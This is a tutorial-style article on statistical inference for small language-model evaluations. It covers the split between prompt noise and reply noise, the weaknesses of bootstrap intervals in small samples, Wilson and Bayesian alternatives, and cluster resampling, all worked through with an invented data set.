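# Statistical inference for small language-model evaluation studies: bootstrap intervals, cluster resampling and the 83 percent overlap rule

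## What a small evaluation study measures and where its noise comes from

An evaluation of a language model is an experiment in which researchers give the model a set of prompts, score its replies, and report a summary of the scores, usually an average. A prompt is one question, scenario or task (some papers say "item"), and a reply is one output the model produces for it. The average is an estimate, because different prompts, or new replies to the same prompts, would have given a different number. Statistical inference is a set of methods for working out how much such a number could have varied by chance.

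On a benchmark with thousands of questions, chance typically moves the average score by about a percentage point. Many evaluations are far smaller, especially those that test for a behaviour, such as deceiving the user, rather than a skill. They may use thirty prompts, or eight, with many replies to each. Chance can then shift the result by ten points or more, so readers need a way to tell whether two models with different scores really differ.

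Published evaluations often omit uncertainty estimates. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is a rough guide to current practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write that most papers on agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) run each task exactly once. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, treats evaluations with fewer than 100 items as common and gives the example of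 a developer who has to pick the best of 8 models and 5 prompt designs using 30 test items. Arawjo also found that almost none of the tools for running such comparisons quantify uncertainty.

### Prompts, replies and scores

In a typical small study, researchers compare two models on a list of prompts. They sample several replies to each prompt from each model, score every reply, average the scores within each prompt, and then average over the prompts. They may instead compare two conditions, such as one model with and without a certain instruction.

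*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a study of how to keep unwanted traits from spreading when developers train a model further, includes an evaluation of this kind. The study put 8 open-ended questions to each model and sampled 100 replies per question. A second language model graded each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The study dropped replies with a coherence below 30, counted the rest as misaligned if their alignment was below 50, and averaged the share of misaligned replies over the 8 questions. The error bars come from three separately trained copies of each model, so they reflect variation between training runs. They don't reflect the choice of questions, because every copy answered the same 8.

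The example throughout is an invented data set of the same shape. Two models, A and B, each give 20 replies to the same 10 prompts, and each reply gets a 1 if it shows some unwanted behaviour and a 0 otherwise. The table lists the number of 1s per prompt.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 80 of 200 | 40% |
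| Model B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 50 of 200 | 25% |

The prompts differ widely in how often they bring out the behaviour. Prompt 1 never does so in either model, while prompt 10 does so in every reply from A and in 16 of 20 from B. The example also assumes that the marks are right. In real studies a judge model often does the marking, and Arawjo shows that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores can produce far too many false findings. An interval for sampling noise does not correct this problem.

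### Two sources of chance

A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random from a set of weighted options, so the same prompt yields different replies on different occasions. Bjarnason and his co-authors measured the effect by running software agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Across twelve combinations of model, supporting program and settings, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of those combinations set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of text is, to zero. In theory that removes the randomness, but one model still solved between 19.8 and 25.2 percent of the tasks, depending on the run, because rounding in the hardware and the grouping of requests on a server also alter the output.

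Lowering the temperature is a doubtful way to reduce noise, even where it removes the randomness in answers. Miller (2024) shows this with a true-or-false test in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and sampling one answer per question adds 1/6 on average, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every question scores 0 or 1. This removes the random part but raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total for one answer per question is no smaller, repeated answers can no longer reduce it, and the model's behaviour has changed.

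The other source of chance is the choice of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, isolates it with an example in which each model always gives the same answers to the same questions. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If every question drawn has an even chance of being one that A can answer, A's total would vary from one set of 100 questions to the next with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions. B's two-question lead means very little against that, even though rerunning the same questions would reproduce it every time.

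Wang calls the variation from sampled replies prediction noise and the variation from the choice of prompts data noise. Their variances add up to the total:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance between replies to the same prompt

How much of the noise comes from repeated runs and how much from the choice of questions depends on the study. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of 37 reasoning questions, put the standard deviation of a model's score at 0.08 from run to run, and at 0.17 when the choice of questions was included. If the two parts are independent, the questions alone account for about 0.15. GPT-5's interval ran from the 96th to the 98th percentile of human performance when it included only run-to-run variation, and from the 86th to the 100th when the questions and the human comparison group were also treated as samples. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä,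 Ataman and Lignos, 2025) found a more even split for four models answering questions in several languages. On a 100-point scale, repeated answers moved the score within a language by 0.4 to 0.8 points on average, depending on the model, and redrawn test questions moved it by 0.6 to 1.2.

### The estimand decides which noise counts

Whether both sources belong in the error bar depends on the estimand, the quantity being estimated. In the example, this could be the rate at which a model shows the behaviour on these ten prompts, or its average rate over all prompts of this kind, of which the ten are a sample. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for tests of skill, between "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized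 accuracy needs the wider interval, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

If the list of prompts is fixed, the only noise comes from sampling the replies. If model A answered the same ten prompts again, prompt 1 would still be mild and prompt 10 would still be provocative. For a prompt with a rate of p, the average of 20 replies has a variance of p(1 − p)/20. Combining these variances across the ten prompts gives A's overall rate a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points over repeated rounds of replies.

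To estimate the rate for all prompts of this kind, we treat a repetition of the study as using ten new prompts, so the uncertainty includes the variation between prompts. Miller's formula divides the standard deviation of the prompt averages by the square root of the number of prompts. A's ten rates range from 0 to 100 percent with a standard deviation of 32.7 points, so the standard error is 32.7/√10, or 10.3 points. That figure already includes the noise from the replies, because each prompt's average contains it. It is nearly four times the standard error that the same 200 replies give when the ten prompts are held fixed.

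Extra replies do little about this. Miller splits the variance of the overall average into

(variance between prompts + average variance of a single reply / K) / n

where n is the number of prompts and K the number of replies to each. With model A's figures, one reply per prompt would leave an uncertainty of about 15.8 points. Twenty replies bring it to 10.3, and an unlimited number would bring it only to 10.0. Past that point only more prompts help.

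Wang accepts treating the list of questions as fixed when the questions themselves are the goal, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a set of particular unsolved problems. In other cases, people read an evaluation as evidence about an ability or a tendency, so the choice of questions has to count as a source of noise. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, likewise argues that the quantity of interest is the average over an unseen "question universe". This seems correct for most studies of behaviour, since people want to learn about more than the particular sentences tested.

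The wider estimand has its own weakness, because Miller's formula assumes that the prompts are random draws from the universe, and they rarely are. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least part of their items. A researcher who writes ten prompts samples only from the prompts they would think of, and an interval cannot correct an unrepresentative selection. It can still show how much the result depends on those ten prompts, which the fixed-list figure leaves out. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing models that screen scientific literature, therefore says that anyone who reports a confidence interval must make clear which population it applies to.

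### Standard errors, intervals and tests

The 2.7 and 10.3 points are both standard errors. A standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would show if researchers repeated the study many times, and the two figures differ because they correspond to different ways of repeating it.

A confidence interval is a range calculated from an estimate and its standard error. A 95 percent interval is usually the estimate plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, which for A over all prompts gives 40 ± 20, or 20 to 60 percent. (With only ten prompts the multiplier should be somewhat larger, so this range is a little too narrow.) If the study were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals built this way should contain the true value. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of lying between 20 and 60 percent, which Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests,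 P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list as a common misinterpretation. Any one interval either contains the true value or does not, and giving it a probability would require further assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misinterpretations in every group, including researchers and teachers of statistics.

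Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. If a procedure's 95 percent intervals contain the true value in only 88 of 100 studies, its coverage is 88 percent and its intervals are too narrow.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference and every other assumption of the analysis held. A p-value of 0.03 means that such a result would occur in 3 in 100 studies of two models with equal rates. It does not mean that there is a 3 percent chance the models are equal. Researchers commonly declare a difference when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

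That threshold sets the false positive rate, which is how often a test finds a difference when there is none. For a test that works as intended, the rate is 5 in 100. Power is how often the test detects a difference of a given size when there is one. A study with 80 percent power for a gap of 15 points will detect a true gap of that size 80 times in 100. Even with that much power, studies often disagree, as Greenland and colleagues point out. Two independent studies with 80 percent power will both detect the difference only 64 percent of the time, and 32 percent of the time one will detect it and the other will miss it.

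### Is model A worse than model B?

Model A showed the unwanted behaviour 15 points more often than model B. If the results are taken to cover only the ten prompts tested, the standard errors are 2.7 points for A and 2.4 for B. The 95 percent intervals, 35 to 45 percent for A and 20 to 30 percent for B, do not overlap, so random variation in the sampled replies is unlikely to explain the gap. If the results are generalised to all prompts of this kind, the standard errors rise to 10.3 and 8.7 points. The intervals widen to 20 to 60 percent for A and 8 to 42 percent for B, and overlap by more than 20 points.

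Separate intervals for the two models don't account for both having answered the same ten prompts, and overlapping intervals don't necessarily mean the models are alike. A reader who relies on the error bars would call A worse in the first case and see no difference in the second.

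## Computing an interval by resampling, and when it comes out too narrow

The intervals in the previous section came from a formula, the estimate plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. Many evaluation teams instead use the bootstrap, a simulation that estimates the uncertainty of a result by recomputing it on samples drawn with replacement from the data. The bootstrap works for almost any summary of the scores, but its intervals are often too narrow when there are only a few dozen observations or fewer.

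The method is easiest to follow when the scores are independent, as when a model answers each prompt once. Suppose the researchers had kept only model A's first reply to each of the ten prompts, and that the replies to prompts 5, 8, 9 and 10 showed the unwanted behaviour. The scores are then four 1s and six 0s, so the estimated rate is 40 percent.

### The bootstrap step by step

To see how much such an estimate varies, researchers could repeat the study thousands of times, testing the model on ten new prompts each time. The bootstrap replaces those new studies with draws from the one study they have. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) explains it as an extension of the common statistical practice of substituting an estimate for an unknown quantity. A standard-error formula substitutes an estimate for one number, the population's standard deviation, while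 the bootstrap substitutes the sample for the whole population.

For n scores, the procedure is:

1. Draw n scores at random from the data, with replacement, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary of interest, here the average, on this resample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times (B times, often 10,000) and keep every result.
4. Take the standard deviation of the B results as the standard error.
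5. For a 95 percent interval, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B results.

Step 5 gives the percentile interval. In the example, one resample might contain six 1s and the next only three. Over many resamples the rates have a standard deviation of 15.5 points, and the percentile interval runs from 10 to 70 percent.

The bootstrap indicates how far off the estimate may be but can't improve it, because the resampled rates centre on the observed 40 percent whatever the true rate is. Increasing B, the number of resamples, adds no information about that error, since the sample size is still the number of test questions. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), which uses 10,000 resamples for all its intervals, notes that B affects only the precision of the simulated percentiles.

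Hesterberg suggests 1,000 resamples for a rough answer and at least 10,000 where accuracy matters. With 1,000, the value reported as the 2.5th percentile could easily be the 1.5th or the 3.5th percentile of the full bootstrap distribution. With 10,000, it will usually lie between the 2.2nd and the 2.8th. For yes-or-no scores, simulation is unnecessary because the number of 1s in a resample follows a binomial distribution with known percentiles. The 10 and 70 percent above are exact percentiles of this kind, so more resamples would not change them.

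### Allowing for bias and skew

The percentile interval works best when the resampled results are spread symmetrically around the estimate. Skewed scores often make the spread lopsided, and statisticians have developed more elaborate versions of the interval for such cases.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, still reads its ends off the resampled results, but at different percentiles. It replaces 2.5 and 97.5 percent with

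Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where z is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentile. The bias term z₀ depends on the share of resampled results that fall below the original estimate. If exactly half do, z₀ is zero. The acceleration term a measures skew, and the usual way to estimate it is to recompute the summary n times, leaving out one score each time. If both terms are zero, the formula returns the ordinary percentiles. If 54 percent of the resampled results fall below the estimate and there is no skew, z₀ is 0.1 and the interval runs from the 3.9th to the 98.5th percentile. This moves it upwards, to make up for the tendency of the resampled results to come out low.

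The studentized interval, also called the bootstrap t, resamples a ratio instead of the summary itself. For each resample it computes

t* = (resampled result − original estimate) / standard error within that resample

and then uses the percentiles of t* in place of ±1.96:

from estimate − (97.5th percentile of t*) × SE to estimate − (2.5th percentile of t*) × SE

The upper percentile sets the lower end because, if resamples often overshoot the estimate by a wide margin, the estimate may have overshot the true value in the same way. This version accounts for how the estimated standard error varies from sample to sample, which the percentile interval ignores. But it works poorly for yes-or-no scores. With nineteen 1s and one 0, 36 percent of resamples contain only 1s, so their standard error is zero and the ratio has no usable value.

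### One recipe for many measures

Resampling is useful mainly because only step 2 changes from one measure to the next. The same few lines of code can produce an interval for a median, the ratio of two models' rates, or a model's place in a ranking.

A common case is the F1 score, which researchers use to grade a classifier, such as a judge model that flags deceptive replies. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged replies that really are deceptive, with recall, the share of deceptive replies that the judge flags. It is not an average of independent scores, so the usual standard-error formula doesn't apply. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, derive an approximate one:

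SE = √( F1 (1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) )

where TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. Any other measure would need its own derivation.

Miller notes that bootstrapping is common even for plain averages, for example in OpenAI's evals framework, but considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. This is right for the average of a large number of scores, because the formula takes one line of arithmetic and gives almost the same standard error as 10,000 bootstrap resamples.

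The argument for using one general method is that people choose the wrong formula. Miller's example is the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the standard error for yes-or-no scores to every score, including fractional ones, for which it tends to be too large. Bowyer and colleagues say the same report gave no intervals for measures that are not simple averages. Resampling for every measure would have avoided both problems.

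The bootstrap doesn't work for every statistic. Hesterberg shows that in small samples the resampled medians jump between a few observed values and don't accurately reflect how the median varies, although the percentile interval for a median is still reasonable. The bootstrap fails completely for the largest value in a sample, so it can't estimate how bad the worst reply could be, because no resample can contain a reply worse than the worst one already seen.

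### Why small samples give narrow intervals

Model A showed the unwanted behaviour in all 20 of its replies to prompt 10. For estimating how often A behaves this way on that prompt alone, the replies are 20 independent observations. Every resample consists of twenty 1s and averages 100 percent, so the percentile interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. This interval is too narrow because it excludes lower true rates that could also produce 20 out of 20. A model with a true rate of 95 percent would do so in 36 percent of studies, and one with a true rate of 90 percent in 12 percent.

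The Wald interval, the ordinary formula for a proportion, has the same fault because its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when the observed rate p is 0 or 1. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), on comparing language models with less feedback, points out that intervals based on the t distribution collapse as well. It therefore treats a standard error of zero as a description of the sample and does not conclude that the population has no variation. In safety work, the problem usually arises when a sample contains no bad replies. For example, 0 bad replies out of 20 would give an interval from 0 to 0.

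Samples in which every run succeeds or every run fails are common when true rates are near 0 or 1. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated evaluations of agents that operate a computer, using success rates based on real results. With three runs per configuration, which it describes as typical, all three runs often had the same outcome. The Wald interval then had zero width. Across all the simulated studies, the Wald interval contained the true value only 25 percent of the time.

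Less extreme samples also give intervals that are too short. The standard error of a proportion shrinks as the observed rate approaches 0 or 1, so a sample that lands too close to either end by chance also gets a narrower interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) finds that, for classifiers with high true scores, a percentile interval that misses the true value usually lies above it, which makes the classifier look too good. By the same arithmetic, an interval that misses the true rate of a rare unwanted behaviour tends to lie below it, which makes the model look safer than it is.

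Resampling also understates the standard error of an average, giving √((n − 1)/n) times the usual estimate. The usual estimate of a population's variance divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, to compensate for measuring them from the sample's own average. The bootstrap treats the sample as the whole population and in effect divides by n. For the ten replies in the example, this gives a standard error of 15.5 points instead of 16.3, which is 5 percent too small. At n = 100 the difference is only half a percent. The error can be severe when a study resamples within small groups. Hesterberg describes a British government survey of welfare cheating with two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error would have been about 30 percent too small.

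Using percentiles also makes the interval too narrow. When the standard deviation is estimated from a few observations, an interval needs a multiplier larger than 1.96 to reach 95 percent coverage. The t distribution gives 2.26 for ten observations and 2.09 for twenty, but the percentile interval roughly corresponds to using 1.96. Together with the understated standard error, this makes the percentile interval about 18 percent narrower than a t interval at n = 10, 9 percent narrower at n = 20 and 2 percent narrower at n = 100.

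Hesterberg describes a simple remedy for these last two losses, the expanded percentile interval, which takes its endpoints from more extreme percentiles of the same resampled results. For ten observations, it uses roughly the 0.9th and 99.1st percentiles, and the example's interval becomes 10 to 80 percent. It doesn't widen the interval for a score of 20 out of 20, because every percentile is 100 percent.

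### Intervals built for a proportion

For a rate based on yes-or-no scores, the Wilson interval, introduced in 1927, is a better method. It includes a candidate rate if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, where the standard error is calculated as if the candidate were the true rate. For a score of 20 out of 20, a candidate rate of 84 percent has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/20), or 8.2 points, and 1.96 standard errors are 16.1 points. The observed rate of 100 percent is 16 points away, so 84 percent is just inside the interval. For a candidate rate of 80 percent, 1.96 standard errors are 17.5 points, but the observed rate is 20 points away, so 80 percent is outside.

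Solving for the two rates on the boundary gives

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the observed rate and z is 1.96. With p = 1 and n = 20, z² is 3.84 and z²/2n is 0.096. The square root reduces to z/2n, so the term after the ± is also 0.096. The denominator is 1.192. The upper end is therefore 1.192/1.192, or 100 percent, and the lower end is 1/1.192, or 83.9 percent. By the same calculation, 0 out of 20 gives 0 to 16.1 percent.

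The midpoint of a Wilson interval is the success rate you would get by adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes, to the data. The Agresti–Coull interval simplifies this by adding two successes and two failures, then applying the ordinary formula.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated from exact binomial probabilities. For 20 successes out of 20, its lower end is the success rate that would produce that result 2.5 percent of the time, which is the twentieth root of 0.025, or 83.2 percent. The interval's coverage is never below 95 percent, but it is usually wider than 95 percent coverage requires.

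A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the study. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the updated distribution after s successes and f failures is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying inside the interval, which is not a valid interpretation of an ordinary confidence interval.

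Anglin proposes a similar repair for the bootstrap and calls it the pseudo-count bootstrap. It adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. For 20 out of 20, the resamples then come from twenty-one 1s and one 0, so they are no longer all identical.

The table compares 95 percent intervals from these methods for the two samples in this section.

| Method | 4 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
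|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 10 to 70% | 100 to 100% |
| Wald | 10 to 70% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 17 to 69% | 84 to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 17 to 69% | 81 to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 12 to 74% | 83 to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 17 to 69% | 84 to 100% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | 17 to 67% | 86 to 100% |

For 4 out of 10, the percentile interval is slightly wider than Wilson's. With yes-or-no scores, the percentile interval is too narrow mostly when the rate is near 0 or 100 percent.

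### How often the intervals contain the true value

Simulation can measure coverage directly, because the researcher sets the true value and counts how many intervals contain it. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. In small samples, coverage was well below the stated level for both the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap interval, which used 10,000 resamples. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every size.

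This design favours the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the rates from narrower ranges, and the Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, which is a safer error than being too narrow. The collapse to zero width also occurred in real results, including those of models that answered all 15 questions of a mathematics competition correctly or all incorrectly.

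Arawjo ran a larger comparison, with 2,000 simulated samples for each combination of method, sample size and type of data. For the synthetic yes-or-no data, Arawjo used twelve true rates between 2 and 98 percent. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from the results of large real benchmarks and used the score on the full benchmark as the true value. The table shows how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate.

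| Sample size | Percentile bootstrap, synthetic | Wilson, synthetic | Percentile bootstrap, real | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 95.6% | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 95.2% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.4% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

The bootstrap does much better on the real data, probably because real benchmarks include more mid-range scores. Seven of the twelve synthetic rates are at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, where samples often contain only successes or only failures. Which column applies therefore depends on the study. A test on which models get half the questions right resembles the real data, and a bootstrap interval from 50 questions would be only slightly too narrow. A search for a behaviour that appears in 2 percent of replies resembles the worst of the synthetic cases.

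The more elaborate bootstraps did not fix this. On the synthetic yes-or-no data at n = 15, BCa intervals covered the true value 67.8 percent of the time and studentized intervals 59.8 percent, both worse than the plain percentile version. The t interval covered it 72.2 percent of the time. The bootstraps can use only the information in the resamples, and when all the scores in a sample are identical, its resamples contain no information about how much scores vary.

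The bootstrap did better on other kinds of score. The percentile interval's coverage rose from 92.1 percent at n = 15 to 94.6 percent at n = 100 for ratings from 1 to 5, and from 86.2 to 94.0 percent for continuous scores between 0 and 1. Arawjo's preferred method for such continuous scores, the logit-t interval, had coverage of about 95 percent throughout. It converts the average m to log-odds, ln(m/(1 − m)), builds a t interval on that scale and converts the endpoints back, so the interval can't extend past 0 or 1. If all the scores are identical, it uses the Clopper–Pearson interval instead.

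Anglin simulated independent texts to study high rates more closely, with true values from 50 to 95 percent and samples of 10 to 250. When the true rate was 95 percent, percentile bootstrap intervals contained it 66 percent of the time with 20 observations and 38 percent with 10. Nearly all the misses came from samples with a perfect score, which give a zero-width interval at 100 percent that excludes the true rate. Perfect scores occur in 36 percent of samples of 20 and 60 percent of samples of 10.

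With one invented success and one invented failure, the pseudo-count bootstrap had coverage of about 95 percent or more at every rate and sample size tested, and its intervals were no wider than BCa's. Anglin found that with two of each, coverage at high true rates sometimes dropped as low as 25 percent in samples under 50, because the correction pulled the interval too far towards the middle.

The results for F1 are similar. Anglin simulated data in which 10 percent of the texts were positive cases. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90 percent coverage. Adding one invented text to each of the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) raised coverage to about 95 percent in almost every condition. Bowyer and colleagues also found the plain bootstrap too narrow for F1, and they recommend a Bayesian interval whose prior makes nearly the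 same correction, adding one to each count.

### Which interval for which score

For a single rate from yes-or-no scores, the Wilson interval is a good default at any sample size. Arawjo recommends it, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or the Bayesian interval, and Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull for its simplicity but considers Wilson equally reasonable. These three intervals differ much less from one another than from the percentile bootstrap. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice when a study must guarantee its stated coverage, for example when it reports an upper limit on the rate of a dangerous behaviour.

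The logit-t interval has the best support for averages of scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as ratings from 1 to 5 or a judge's grades from 0 to 100, once the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary t interval does nearly as well for ratings from 1 to 5. For scores with no upper limit, such as cost or reply length, the appropriate choice is a t interval, or the studentized bootstrap if a few large values dominate. Hesterberg warns that the textbook minimum of 30 observations is far too low for the t interval when data are skewed, and suggests thinking in terms of 5,000.

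Resampling is still the practical choice for measures without a convenient formula. For F1 and other measures computed from counts, the pseudo-count version or its Bayesian counterpart is better than the plain bootstrap. The percentile interval is acceptable for a median. For a ranking based on a few dozen prompts, it is a rough guide and probably too narrow. Arawjo advises against using any bootstrap interval with fewer than 100 observations, which seems right wherever one of the formulas above applies.

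All of these methods treat each score as independent. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 33 to 47 percent when applied to all 200 of model A's replies, compared with 20 to 60 percent from the ten prompt averages. The formula is correct for 200 independent replies, but model A gave 20 replies to each prompt, and replies to the same prompt resemble one another.

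## Choosing what to resample: replies, prompts or groups of prompts

The interval of 33 to 47 percent corresponds to a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or 3.5 percentage points. Model A's ten prompt averages give a standard error of 10.3 points. The variance (the standard error squared) is about nine times larger when calculated from the prompt averages instead of the individual replies.

The smaller figure is wrong for the wider estimand because replies to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Once A has shown the behaviour in ten out of ten replies to prompt 10, ten more replies improve the estimate of its rate on that prompt but provide no information about an eleventh. If a model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, twenty replies per prompt would contain as much information as one, yet the formula for independent replies would shrink the standard error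 by a factor of √20, or 4.5. Rerunning the same ten prompts enough times would make the interval arbitrarily narrow. Miller calls a standard error from pooled replies inconsistent, meaning that it does not settle on the right value even in a very large study.

### Measuring how alike the replies are

Statisticians call a group of observations that resemble one another a cluster. Here, each prompt's 20 replies form a cluster. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

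ρ = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

ρ is also the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. If ρ is 0, every prompt has the same underlying rate and the replies can be treated as independent. If ρ is 1, all replies to a given prompt are identical.

For model A, the scores within a prompt have an average variance of 0.1516. The ten prompt averages have a variance of 0.1067, but 0.1516/20 = 0.0076 of that is noise from the replies. The variance between prompts is therefore 0.0991, so ρ is 0.0991/(0.0991 + 0.1516), or 0.395.

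The effect on the standard error follows in a few lines. Write the score of reply j to prompt i as μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where μ is the overall rate, bᵢ is the gap between prompt i's own rate and μ, and eᵢⱼ is the gap between one reply's score and its prompt's rate. If the total variance is σ², then b has variance ρσ² and e has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging k replies divides the variance of e by k but leaves b untouched, because all k replies share it. One prompt's average therefore has a variance of

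ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

and averaging over N independent prompts divides this by N:

variance of the mean = (σ²/N) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

This is the split between prompts and replies from the first section, with the two parts written as shares of the total. If all Nk replies were independent, the variance would be only σ²/(Nk). The true variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For model A it is 1 + 19 × 0.395, or 8.5, so the 200 replies are worth about 24 independent ones. (The ratio of nearly nine above is slightly higher because the formula for independent replies puts the total variance at 0.240 instead of 0.251.)

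A small intraclass correlation (ρ) can still matter if there are many replies per prompt. With ρ at 0.05 and 100 replies per prompt, the design effect is almost 6.

### More prompts or more replies

As the first section showed, extra replies per prompt soon stop helping, because (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k never falls below ρ, while N divides the whole variance. The table shows model A's standard error for different numbers of prompts and replies per prompt, keeping σ² and ρ at the values above.

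| Prompts | Replies to each | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 11.4 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 10.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7.6 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

Spreading the original 200 replies over 40 prompts would nearly halve the standard error. The formula for independent replies, applied to the actual study, gave the same figure as the last row, so that formula describes a study with 200 different prompts.

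New prompts usually cost more than new replies, especially if each is a long scenario that someone has to write and check. If a new prompt costs as much as c replies, the best number of replies per prompt for a fixed budget is

k = √( c(1 − ρ)/ρ )

With model A's ρ, the best number of replies per prompt is about four if a prompt takes as many resources as ten replies. Twenty would be best only if a prompt took as many resources as 260 replies.

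The value of ρ is hard to guess in advance. In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed published estimates for five small models on mathematics and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with five replies per question. They measured the difference in score between asking a model to reason step by step and asking for the answer directly. The estimates of ρ ran from about 0 to 0.89. On the mathematics questions, using five replies instead of one narrowed the interval by 54 percent for Qwen 3 8B, where ρ was 0.02, but by only 3 percent for Gemma 3 12B, where it was 0.89. The engineers therefore recommend starting with three or five replies, estimating ρ from them and then deciding whether more are worth collecting. This is sound advice for a study that can still add prompts, because the two parts of the variance can't be separated with only one reply per prompt.

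The same trade-off appears when people check a classifier against hand-labelled texts from several authors, with each author's texts forming a cluster. Anglin calculates the 95 percent interval for 400 texts, a true score of 90 percent and ρ of 0.1. It extends 4.3 points either side of the estimate with ten texts from each of 40 authors, and 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight authors.

### Two bootstraps for clustered data

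The bootstrap in the previous section drew single scores. For clustered data, the draws have to follow the way in which the study obtained its prompts and replies. The cluster bootstrap draws whole prompts:

1. Draw N prompts at random, with replacement, from the N prompts in the study.
2. Take all k replies to each drawn prompt. A prompt that comes up twice contributes its replies twice.
3. Compute the summary of interest on this resample.
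4. Repeat many times, and take the standard deviation and the percentiles of the results as before.

Resampling whole prompts with all their replies is the same as bootstrapping the prompt averages when the summary is a plain average and every prompt has the same number of replies. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, use the method for more complicated measures of how varied a model's output is. They sampled 100 replies to each of 100 prompts per task and kept each prompt's replies together in all 2,000 resamples, so the error bars for each task are based on 100 clusters rather than 10,000 independent replies.

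The two-stage, or hierarchical, bootstrap changes step 2 by drawing k replies with replacement from each drawn prompt's k replies. If a prompt is drawn more than once, its replies are redrawn each time.

The table gives the standard error of model A's rate under four ways of resampling the same 200 scores.

| What the bootstrap draws | Standard error | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|
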